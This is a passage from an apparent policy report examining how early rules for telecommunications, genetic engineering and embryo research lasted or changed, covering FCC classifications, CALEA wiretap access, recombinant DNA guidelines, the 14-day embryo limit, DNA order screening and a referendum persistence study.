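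Blevins also thinks the famous rules mattered less than other FCC decisions of the 1960s and 1970s, which let customers attach devices, connect private networks and resell capacity, and let new companies compete with AT&T. By the time the FCC finished its second inquiry in 1980, data services had already grown. In his view, the inquiries mainly contributed information. Computer companies publicly described, for the first time, how slow, expensive and restrictive telephone service was for their purposes, and other proceedings drew on their evidence. In 1968, for example, the FCC received a motion to take account of the inquiry when it considered an application from MCI, a would-be competitor to AT&T. The FCC approved MCI's service the following year.

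If Blevins is right, this is a rare documented case of a government cheaply gathering information about a new technology and then acting on it. His evidence can't show that the FCC would have decided differently without the inquiry. The circumstances were also favorable. The computer companies had every reason to be frank, since they were complaining about AT&T rather than reporting on themselves, and the FCC already had the power to overrule AT&T.

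### A temporary exemption that stayed

As AT&T's monopoly ended, the FCC needed a way for long-distance companies to pay for using local networks. In 1983 it created access charges, which these companies paid by the minute. It exempted providers of enhanced services, who could instead buy ordinary business lines at a flat monthly rate. The FCC described the exemption as temporary and meant to spare a small industry a sudden jump in costs.

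In 1987 the FCC proposed to end the exemption of online services from per-minute access charges. Computer users protested against what they called a "modem tax", and the agency dropped the proposal the next year. By 1999 there were more than 6,000 American internet providers, many of which sold unlimited access for about $20 a month, as Oxman reports. In Britain most people also paid for each minute of the telephone call. Oxman notes that American providers earned over $15 billion in 1998, while providers in all of Europe earned $4 billion. The exemption was one reason for the gap, but the American market also had cheaper leased lines and more competition.

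The exemption also had drawbacks. Sidak and Spulber argue in *Cyberjam* that providers who paid nothing extra for long calls had no reason to limit them, so internet users congested the local network. For years, local telephone companies asked for the exemption to be removed.

The exemption had no expiry date, unlike the World Trade Organization's customs moratorium, so the FCC had to act to end it, and each year more voters would have noticed the change.

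### Net neutrality and the Sixth Circuit

In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which also contained Section 230, Congress wrote the FCC's distinction into law, calling basic services "telecommunications services" and enhanced services "information services". The FCC had been able to redraw the old categories because it had created them itself, but now it could only argue about which statutory category a service belonged in.

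Broadband is hard to classify as either a telecommunications service or an information service, because the same company moves a customer's data and provides the internet service. In 1998 the FCC treated the transmission part of DSL, which carries data at high speed over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. From 2002 it classed cable broadband as an information service, and the Supreme Court allowed this in its 2005 Brand X decision. *Regulatory Status of VoIP in the Post-Brand X World* (Ellig and Walling, 2006) explains that, under the ruling, the FCC's classification held as long as it was reasonable, even if a court would have chosen differently. The FCC then reclassified DSL as an information service too.

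The FCC could impose the strongest duties, such as serving everyone on fair terms, only on telecommunications services. Supporters of the change thought those duties were out of date. The Free State Foundation (2009), a think tank that favors deregulation, argued that broadband companies faced competition and no longer had the market power that worried the FCC in the 1970s. Opponents wanted net neutrality, a rule that internet providers must not block or slow particular websites or charge them for priority. In 2014 an appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose the core of such a rule on an information service.

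The FCC's classification of broadband then changed with the party in control. A Democratic majority made broadband a telecommunications service in 2015, a Republican majority reversed this in 2017, and a Democratic majority restored it in 2024. Courts upheld both the 2015 decision and its reversal. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Pragmatic, Progressive* (2020), judges who disagreed with the FCC's 2017 analysis let it stand because they felt bound to defer to the agency. The federation, which supports net neutrality, predicted that a future FCC would reverse the 2017 decision.

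In June 2024 the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, therefore decided for itself what the Telecommunications Act of 1996 meant. It ruled that broadband is an information service and struck down the 2024 net neutrality rules, which it had already put on hold. The groups defending the rules announced in August 2025 that they would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. Another appeals court had let California's own net neutrality law stand in 2022, so protection now depends on the state.

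A distinction that worked well as an agency rule became a problem once Congress wrote it into a statute. Before the Sixth Circuit's ruling, three of the FCC's five commissioners could change how the law treated broadband, but now a change almost certainly requires Congress. The earlier arrangement also had a serious flaw, because companies could not plan around a rule that lasted only until the next administration. The ability to change a rule is worth much less when each new majority uses it to reverse the last one than when officials use it to act on what they have learned.

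Some of the difficulty comes from keeping only half of the original policy. In the 1970s the FCC could safely leave data services unregulated because telephone companies had to rent the underlying lines to any company on regulated terms. By the end of 2005 it had removed most of those duties from broadband but kept its promise not to regulate the services that ran over it.

### Wiretap access

On the day in August 2005 when the FCC moved DSL into the lightly regulated category, it also ruled that broadband companies were telecommunications carriers under a different law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Congress passed CALEA in 1994 at the urging of the FBI, which feared losing the ability to tap calls as telephone companies switched to digital equipment. The law requires carriers to design their networks so that they can isolate one customer's communications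 and deliver them to the government when a court or other lawful authority allows it.

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) is an early rule that directly preserves an option, since police can decide later whom to tap. But the option belongs to the police, while carriers and their customers bear most of the costs.

The most visible cost was money. Congress provided $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment they had installed by the start of 1995, and carriers generally paid for anything later. More than nine years after the act passed, the FBI had paid or committed about $450 million to equipment makers but had no agreements with carriers to install the modifications at its priority locations, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004). A later audit reported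 an FBI estimate that only 10% to 20% of wireline telephone switches complied, according to a newspaper column (Bradner 2007). The auditors could not verify such figures because neither the FBI nor the FCC knew how many carriers there were.

The FCC based the 2005 extension on a clause covering services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. It applied the clause to broadband companies with their own networks and to internet calling services that connect to ordinary telephones. Colleges and other organizations sued, partly because they feared the cost of rebuilding campus networks. The D.C. Circuit (2006), another federal appeals court, ruled for the FCC. A law written for telephone companies thus came to cover these internet services without a vote in Congress.

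The less visible harm was to the networks' security. Any system that lets a carrier copy a customer's calls for the police can also copy them for an intruder. Security experts warned Congress about this in 1994. Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, called their fears "unfounded and misplaced", as Senator Ron Wyden (2024) recalled in a letter to the FCC and the Justice Department. Congress told the FCC to make carriers secure their wiretap systems. In 1997 one commenter asked the FCC to require measures such as audit trails and intrusion detection. The FCC declined because it did not want to "micro-manage" companies.

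Evidence that the experts were right came slowly. In 2004, intruders reportedly breached Greece's largest mobile phone company and used its lawful intercept system to spy on the prime minister and senior officials. Chinese hackers reportedly broke into Google's surveillance system in 2009. The FCC kept its general rules for another fifteen years.

In the fall of 2024, American officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had broken into at least eight American communications companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the hackers may have entered the companies' wiretap systems, which could have let China identify the people American agencies were watching. That November, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied information connected with court-ordered law enforcement requests, collected call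 records, and intercepted the communications of some people in government and politics.

CALEA was only partly to blame for the intrusion. The hackers got in through publicly known flaws that companies had not fixed, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). They could have stolen call records from a network with no wiretap system, and carriers would have had to respond to court orders even without CALEA. But the law required every carrier to build the same general kind of access, which made each of them a more valuable target. The worked example for a reporting law had no term for this kind of harm, which falls on third parties and arises because the rule works as intended.

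In December 2024, federal officials advised Americans at risk of surveillance to use encrypted messaging, which a carrier's wiretap system cannot read, although the FBI had complained for years that encryption kept it from getting evidence.

The FCC finally acted in January 2025, five days before a new administration took office. It ruled that CALEA requires carriers to protect their networks against all unauthorized interception, and that they were unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords. It also proposed that a wide range of communications companies write and follow security plans. Trade groups for the telephone, wireless and cable industries asked it to reconsider.

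In November 2025 the FCC withdrew both the ruling and the proposal by a vote of two to one. The majority wrote that CALEA's security provision concerns wiretaps in one part of a carrier's network and does not govern how carriers run the rest. It also objected that the earlier commission had acted without public notice, and it preferred voluntary steps carriers had already agreed to, such as faster repairs and more information sharing. Anna Gomez dissented, arguing in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the intrusions had shown how few incentives companies have to fix such weaknesses.

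The FBI got wiretapping extended to the internet within a few years of asking, and the extension has lasted for more than twenty years. The first specific security duty took three decades to arrive and lasted only ten months. Officials had the power to make either change, but the FBI had a clear interest in wider wiretapping and the staff to pursue it. Customers would have gained from a security duty, but they had no comparable advocate, and most did not know the wiretap systems existed.

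The government has also had trouble protecting its own side of the system. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating an intrusion into a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. According to *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, the hackers got past the FBI's defenses through a commercial internet provider's infrastructure. The government did not identify them. Any rule that gathers sensitive information in one place creates a similar target, so the FBI's experience weakens Winter and Bullock's case for sending AI companies' confidential reports to federal agencies instead of the states.

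In September 2026, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a set of security practices for telephone and internet companies, with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*). Participation would be voluntary, but companies would still have to build the wiretap access.

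## What became of the early rules for genetic engineering and embryo research?

Scientists proposed the first rules for their own genetic engineering experiments before anyone had been hurt or any government had asked them to. The United States made those rules a condition of research grants and began loosening them within three years. Europe wrote its own rules into law in 1990 and did not loosen them for gene-edited crops until 2026.

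### The pause and the 1976 guidelines

By the early 1970s biologists could cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another, producing recombinant DNA. They often put the new DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some worried that they might accidentally create a germ that caused disease or resisted antibiotics, and that it would escape from the lab.

In 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger. In July 1974 the academy's panel, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risk (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and it called for an international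 meeting.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They had no accidents to study, so they ranked experiments by how dangerous each seemed and set precautions to match. Most of the work, which had been paused for about seven months, could then resume. Laboratories appear to have kept to the pause.

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The lowest was for experiments with harmless organisms, and the highest required airlocks, elaborate ventilation and protective clothing. Biological containment meant using bacteria or viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also banned a few experiments, including the deliberate release of any organism containing recombinant DNA.

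Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director, preferred guidelines to regulations partly because NIH could revise them more easily. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to keep their NIH grants, and other federal agencies adopted them for their own grantees. Most companies complied voluntarily.

### How evidence loosened the guidelines

Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines needed revision within six months but stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had not set out a procedure for making them, so opponents could object to how it made a change, regardless of the evidence for the change. Environmental law required a study of the guidelines' effects, which NIH did not finish until October 1977. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research.

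All this took up a lot of officials' time. Fredrickson spent a third to a half of his working hours on the controversy from 1976 to 1978, according to the National Library of Medicine. Estimates of a rule's burden usually count the time of the people who have to comply, and would leave out the time officials spend.

Meanwhile, evidence was growing that the danger was smaller than people had feared. In June 1977 NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, on the bacteria that researchers used. Specialists in infectious disease thought *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Fredrickson concedes that the molecular biologists who drafted the 1976 rules should have consulted such specialists from the start.

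Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, tested the danger by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 bacteria and exposing mice to them. Opponents sued to stop the experiment, but a federal judge ruled for the government in March 1978. The results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

Supporters of looser rules could also point out that nobody had reported any harm. That was weaker evidence, since a few years without an accident can't rule out rare accidents.

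The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and shifted more responsibility to researchers' own institutions. They also fixed the procedural problem by requiring NIH to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, and requiring the committee to discuss the change in public before the director decided.

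NIH then relaxed its rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all studies, and let many researchers notify only a local biosafety committee. It lowered containment again in November, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research after representatives of the local committees wrote to request the exemption.

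That year David Baltimore, who had helped organize Asilomar, and the biologist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The committee considered the proposal for ten months, then voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, Johnson reports. NIH could adjust even the ban on releasing organisms, and in 1983 it approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost. A judge blocked the test the next year because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. A company sprayed the bacteria on strawberry plants in 1987.

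The risk turned out to be minor, and most of the guidelines' burden was then lifted. They had made researchers' work harder for several years. Their benefit to researchers is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Congress might have passed a stricter law. Between 1976 and 1979, members introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, including proposals for a total moratorium and for licensing laboratories, but Congress passed none. The guidelines probably made a law seem less urgent, but scientists also lobbied hard against the bills.

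Fredrickson thought people might someday regard the affair as an aberration, but he still believed the scientists had been right to pause, because uncertainty about a risk is itself a reason for caution.

### What the scientists left out

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that NIH had a conflict of interest, since it would regulate the research it paid for. Later critics have objected to the agenda at Asilomar, where the organizers set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings and concentrated on laboratory accidents. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, and two colleagues argued in 2015 that this focus reduced a broad public question to a technical one, which scientists could answer for everyone else.

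The record partly supports the critics. In June 1982 NIH's committee considered a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided that the 1972 treaty against such weapons was enough. The Soviet Union had joined that treaty and was secretly running a very large biological weapons program, which went on to use genetic engineering. A ban in NIH's guidelines would not have stopped the Soviet program, but the committee was relying on a treaty with which nobody could verify compliance.

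The public gained some influence over the rules for preventing laboratory accidents. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on genetic engineering research at Harvard and MIT and set up its own committee to review it. In December 1978 the health secretary added 14 members to NIH's committee, six of whom were not biologists. Fredrickson, the NIH director, had feared that lay members would not understand the science, but he later supported the change because it eased political tension. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so its rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

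### The end of the committee's original role

As the danger from laboratory bacteria faded, the committee turned to gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients. In 1996 NIH proposed that the committee stop approving individual trials and shrink from 25 members to 15. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already reviewing the same trials. The committee lost its power to approve trials in 1997, but researchers still had to register them and report serious problems to NIH.

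In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then found that researchers using the same type of virus had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. The reporting rule had existed for years, but hardly anyone had checked whether researchers followed it.

In 2018 NIH proposed deleting the registration and reporting requirements for gene therapy because they duplicated existing regulation. The change took effect in April 2019. NIH also renamed the committee and broadened its brief to cover emerging biotechnologies.

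The guidelines are still in force after fifty years. NIH amended them in 2024 to cover gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, and in 2025 it began a wider effort to modernize its oversight of laboratory safety.

### Europe regulates the method

In 1990 European governments adopted two directives on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), one for laboratories and one for release into the environment. The directives defined a GMO by how it was made, as an organism whose genetic material had been altered "in a way that does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". Anyone who wanted to sell one needed a risk assessment and an authorization.

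The directive on release exempted mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the plants they like. Breeders had done this for decades. When the European Union replaced the directive in 2001, it kept the definition and the exemption but made the other requirements stricter.

Gene editing did not fit this scheme well. CRISPR, a tool that Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, lets a breeder change a chosen gene without leaving foreign DNA behind. The result can be identical to a plant that radiation might have produced. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that gene-edited plants were GMOs, and that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. Two identical plants could therefore fall under different rules, and an inspector might have no way to tell which rules applied to which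 plant.

The European Commission proposed a new law in 2023, and the Parliament and the member governments adopted it on June 17, 2026. According to Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, it creates two categories. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials verify that they qualify. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GMO rules. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants* notes that the Parliament insisted on keeping plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides out of the first category.

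The new rules apply two years after the law enters into force, so breeders must wait until 2028. Regnault-Roger and colleagues point out that gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms remain under the old definition. A coalition of 30 farming and food organizations said the negotiations had lasted more than eight years, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

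Lock-in does not explain all of this. Many European voters and several governments distrusted genetically modified food and would have opposed a looser law whatever the definition. Supporters of the 2018 ruling could also argue that the rule worked, because it covered a technology that nobody had foreseen in 1990 and held it back until legislators had decided what to do. Seeds and pollen spread, so the argument that Europe kept its options open while other countries tried the technology has some merit.

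But Europe was slow to use what those countries learned. Farmers elsewhere have grown genetically modified crops on a large scale since 1996, while European legislators took thirty-six years to change the basic definition for plants, and then changed it only for some plants. The early rule kept the choice open but made the eventual decision much harder to reach.

The United States never wrote a comparable definition into a statute. In 1986 it decided to regulate biotechnology under existing laws for food, pesticides and plant pests. This let the Department of Agriculture exempt many gene-edited plants by regulation in 2020. But a federal court struck down that regulation in December 2024, so plant breeders cannot always rely on rules that an agency can change easily.

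### The 14-day limit on human embryos

Rules for research on human embryos began with a 14-day limit on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory, which was longer than any laboratory could manage at the time. An American government advisory board cautiously supported research within that limit in 1979, a year after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization (IVF). In Britain, a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984.

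The 14-day limit on embryo research had a biological basis. Around that time the primitive streak appears, a visible line of cells that marks the first real organization of the body. Some people regard this stage as the beginning of an individual because an embryo can no longer split into twins after it.

At the time, embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days. Matthews, Iltis and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (2021) that researchers therefore gave up nothing by accepting the limit. People who opposed all embryo research, however, gave up their demand for a complete ban. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the limit has become a real compromise only now that embryos can be kept alive long enough to reach it.

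The 14-day limit may have helped researchers in the 1980s more than that suggests. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favor of a bill that would have banned embryo research, and the bill failed only because it ran out of time. The same year, British medical bodies set up a voluntary authority that inspected laboratories and approved projects within the limit. When Parliament voted again in 1990, it had seen the limit work in practice, and it permitted the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made it a crime to go beyond 14 days and created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

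Other countries copied the limit. Almost every country that specifically permits embryo research has some version of it, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. Some countries, including Germany and Italy, ban the research altogether. The United States bars federal funding for it but sets no national limit on privately funded work.

In 2016 a team in the United States and another in Britain reported growing embryos for nearly two weeks. Both stopped before the 14-day limit, which was law in Britain but only a norm for the American team. Scientists elsewhere appear to have respected the limit too, whether or not their country's law required it. The limit therefore held for at least several years after it began to restrict their research. This is a somewhat encouraging precedent for AI developers' if-then commitments, although embryologists depend on public funding and permission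 in a way that large AI companies do not.

Pressure to change the limit soon followed. Researchers want to study the third and fourth weeks of development, when the spinal cord and the first organs form and many pregnancies fail. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) listed growth beyond 14 days as prohibited in its 2016 guidelines, but removed it from that list in 2021. *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* (Clark, Brivanlou and colleagues, 2021) reports that most of the working group favored extending the limit, although some members disagreed. The group thought a blanket ban could hold back important research, and recommended that countries hold public discussions before allowing longer experiments.

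The working group also recorded arguments for keeping the limit, including that scientists had only just gained access to the second week of development and still had plenty to learn there. Others worry that abandoning a limit as soon as it starts to constrain research would suggest that scientists cannot be trusted to keep a compromise.

The ISSCR's decision did not change the limit in Britain, which only Parliament can alter. In 2024 the HFEA recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent ethics body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Each project that went beyond 14 days would have to justify its own time limit, which the HFEA would enforce as a condition of the license.

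The Nuffield proposal followed a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that the public heard about the benefits from the scientists who stand to gain most. She adds that scientists' earlier promises about embryo research now look exaggerated, and wonders whether the 14-day limit was ever a moral constraint or just a signal that some things were off limits.

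Smajdor's doubt would also apply to the new limit. Nobody has grown a human embryo for anywhere near 30 days, so Parliament would again be adopting a limit that current methods cannot reach. The individual limits in the Nuffield proposal partly address this doubt, because they would bind researchers from the first project.

The rule also has a gap, because scientists can now coax stem cells into structures that resemble early embryos. These embryo models do not start with fertilization, so there is no fertilization date to count from, and some mimic events from around day 17 without ever forming a primitive streak. They fall outside Britain's law. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics advises against simply treating them as embryos and says that a similar legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. It wants Parliament to define the models separately and ban implanting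 them in a womb. British scientists already follow a voluntary code, published in 2024, and the ISSCR (2025) has updated its guidelines on the models.

Parliament has amended the 1990 act before, most extensively in 2008, but left the 14-day limit alone because nobody then needed a longer one. Researchers began growing embryos close to the limit ten years ago, and the regulator asked for a change two years ago, but the limit still stands. Matthews and colleagues think the long public discussion before 1990 is one reason it has lasted, and would want a comparable process before anyone replaces it.

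### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists now usually order at least some of their DNA from companies. They email a sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it back. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA this way and had it delivered to a home address.

In 2009, before governments responded, five gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. They agreed to check every gene order against a database of dangerous sequences and to verify the customer's identity. In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued similar voluntary guidance, which recommended checking stretches of at least 200 DNA letters for matches to pathogens and toxins that the government already controlled.

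The consortium estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Most scientists can therefore get their DNA from companies that screen, but the figure is a poor measure of safety, because a person who wants to build a dangerous virus can look for a company in the other 20%. Companies that screen also pay for the checks and may lose customers to those that do not.

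The screening is also imperfect. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists showed that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade screening software. The software's makers were able to fix most of the problem before the team published because there were a few established tools to fix.

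Attempts to make screening binding have gone slowly. In April 2024 the Biden White House published a framework under which researchers with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. The White House also planned to shorten the stretch of DNA that suppliers check from 200 letters to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, soon after the purchasing requirement was due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement.

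The Trump administration supported screening despite the reversal. Trump's order called for better enforcement, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 again proposed that federally funded institutions use only suppliers that screen. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union as part of a biotechnology law. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require American suppliers to screen.

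The voluntary practice did make these proposals possible, because legislators can require something that most of the industry already does with existing software and trained staff. However, more than fifteen years passed between the federal guidance and the Senate bill, and during that time the people whom screening is meant to stop could buy from companies that did not screen.

### Editing genes that children inherit

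Changes to an embryo's genes pass to that person's descendants. From the 1980s on, when nobody could do such heritable editing reliably, NIH declined to consider proposals for it. CRISPR later made it look practical. In December 2015, scientists at an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to try it in a pregnancy until the safety questions were settled and there was broad agreement in society.

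The summit statement was not enforceable, and scientists soon began to qualify it. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. Critics thought this weakened the norm.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. The edit was meant to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children from infection. A third child with an edited genome was born the next year. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade such work but carried no criminal penalties. A court convicted him of practicing medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison.

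Several American scientists knew about the project beforehand. Some advised him against it, but none made it public, and there was no international body they could have reported it to. The world found out when a journalist came across the trial's registration documents. In 2020, an international commission recommended setting up such a reporting channel.

One violation of this norm matters far more than one crawler ignoring robots.txt, because the edited children will carry the changes all their lives and may pass them on. But the violation did not lead to others. Scientists condemned it almost unanimously, and governments strengthened their rules. In 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in serious cases. British law already forbade this. In the United States, Congress has barred the FDA since 2015 from considering applications for trials of the procedure. The ban is part of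 an annual spending law, so it works like a one-year sunset clause. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks.

The wording of the professional norm has meanwhile softened. In 2021 the ISSCR moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", and some people argued that this prepared the way for it, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. The organizers of the 2023 international summit called heritable editing unacceptable "at this time". Phrases like these leave room for a later decision, which is reasonable if the science may improve, but they also signal to investors that the ban might end.

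By late 2025 several American start-ups were raising money to work on editing embryos. At least one, Preventive, had raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy until research showed the method was safe. Earlier that year three associations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies had called for a ten-year moratorium. Unlike the earlier statements, their proposal would set a minimum length for the restraint, but the associations have no power over companies that are not members.

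## What makes an early rule last, and does lasting help?

The table compares seventeen early rules for the internet, telephone and radio networks, genetic engineering, and embryo research. A permission is a rule that lifts an existing ban.

| Early rule | Kind | Cost when adopted | Who could change it | Did it last? | Did anyone exercise the option? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt (1994) | Technical convention | Minutes per website | Engineers, though crawlers could ignore it | Yes, but compliance is falling | Yes, in the EU's AI code of practice |
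| Section 230 (1996) | Promise not to regulate | No public money; people harmed by posts paid | Congress, and courts by interpretation | Yes | Congress narrowed it once |
| Cookie default (1997) | Technical default | A threat to advertising networks | Browser makers | No | No |
| U.S. internet tax ban (1998) | Promise not to regulate | Little lost revenue | Congress | Yes | No, Congress only widened it |
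| WTO customs moratorium (1998) | Promise not to regulate | Little lost revenue | Any member could block renewal | Until 2026, with gaps | No member charged duties |
| Do Not Track (2009) | Technical convention | A threat to advertisers | Browser makers and advertisers | No | Only through its successor |
| Carterfone (1968) | Permission | AT&T's control of equipment | FCC | Yes | Yes, for modems and fax machines |
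| Basic and enhanced services (1980) | Definition | Little for data companies | FCC, then Congress from 1996 | Yes | Yes, in both directions, until 2025 |
| Access-charge exemption (1983) | Temporary exemption | Lost revenue for local telephone companies | FCC | Yes | No, the FCC backed down in 1988 |
| Unlicensed spread spectrum (1985) | Permission | A $55,652 study and frequencies few companies wanted | FCC | Yes | Yes, for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth |
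| CALEA wiretap access (1994) | Mandate | $500 million, plus carriers' own costs | Congress, and the FCC by interpretation | Yes | Yes, by the police |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines (1976) | Grant condition | Slower research and much official time | NIH | Yes | Yes, NIH loosened them from 1979 |
| Gene therapy reporting (in force by 1997) | Disclosure duty | Paperwork | NIH | Until 2019 | Barely |
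| EU definition of a GMO (1990) | Definition | An authorization for each product | EU institutions jointly | Yes | In 2026, for some plants |
| 14-day embryo limit (British law from 1990) | Prohibition | Nothing, for researchers at the time | Parliament | Yes | Not yet |
| DNA order screening (2009) | Norm | A check on every order | The companies | Yes | Not yet, but pending bills build on it |
| No heritable gene editing (2015) | Norm | Little at the time | Scientific bodies | Yes, with one known breach | Partly, as governments tightened laws |

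Only the cookie default and Do Not Track never took hold. Most of the other rules lasted more than ten years, but several did little to widen later choices. The gene therapy rule is the only plain disclosure duty in the table, so it is the most similar to SB 53's reporting duties. It lasted about two decades, but many researchers ignored it.

Nearly all of the early rules put little burden on the people who adopted them, so a light burden at adoption does not distinguish the useful rules from the rest. Some, such as Section 230 and CALEA, put part of the burden on people who had no say in the decision.

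### What close referendums show about persistence

Zachary Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford, measured how much difference winning a vote makes decades later. According to the abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he traced more than 800 state policies that had been the subject of close American referendums since 1900. He counted a referendum as close if it came within 2.5 percentage points of the share needed to pass, usually half. A measure that won 51% of the vote was probably much like one that won 49%, so any large difference decades later between measures that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed is probably due to the vote itself. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

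Narrowly passing a policy raised the chance that it was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers passed within a few years or decades of their defeat, but the gap then closed very slowly. Analysts who estimate the value of lobbying often assume that a victory gains about five extra years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the true figure is more than ten times higher.

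He found much the same pattern regardless of topic, political leaning or projected effect on the state's budget. Smaller samples from Congress and referendums abroad looked similar, except that bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

He attributes this to people losing interest. A measure reaches the ballot when interest in its subject is unusually high, and afterward interest falls back to normal. Few people then campaign to repeal a measure that passed or to revive one that failed. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds after living with a policy, or that having a policy in place created supporters for it. Policies likely to attract more interest after the vote lasted somewhat less well.

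These results are awkward for both sides of the dispute over early rules. Rinehart's case for waiting assumes that a government that declines to act now will reconsider later, but more than 60% of the narrowly rejected policies were still not in force a century later, so a rejection often lasts for a long time. Supporters of cheap rules can expect their rules to last, but if a rule lasts because nobody is paying attention to it, its reports probably go unread too.

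More reassuringly, states often repeal obsolete policies, which is why the effect of passing grew when Freitas-Groff left out those that were arguably obsolete. The reporting-law example assumed an 80% chance that an unneeded law would stay in force. That is about the share of all narrowly passed policies still in force after a century, so it may be too pessimistic for a law that has plainly outlived its purpose.

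Close votes are also unusual. *Structural Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) examines referendums on school spending, where narrow approval raised local house prices. It notes that a decisive result could have an effect of a different size or even direction, because places that vote decisively differ from evenly split ones. Freitas-Groff's own simulation suggests that persistence after a century is about a quarter weaker for measures with more than 55% support, since popular measures tend to pass eventually anyway.

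Early rules for new technologies also differ from these referendums because voters seldom decide technical questions such as how much power a radio transmitter may use, and an agency can revisit a question without waiting for a campaign. The study measured whether some version of a policy was in force, not whether anyone obeyed it or benefited from it.

### Path dependence

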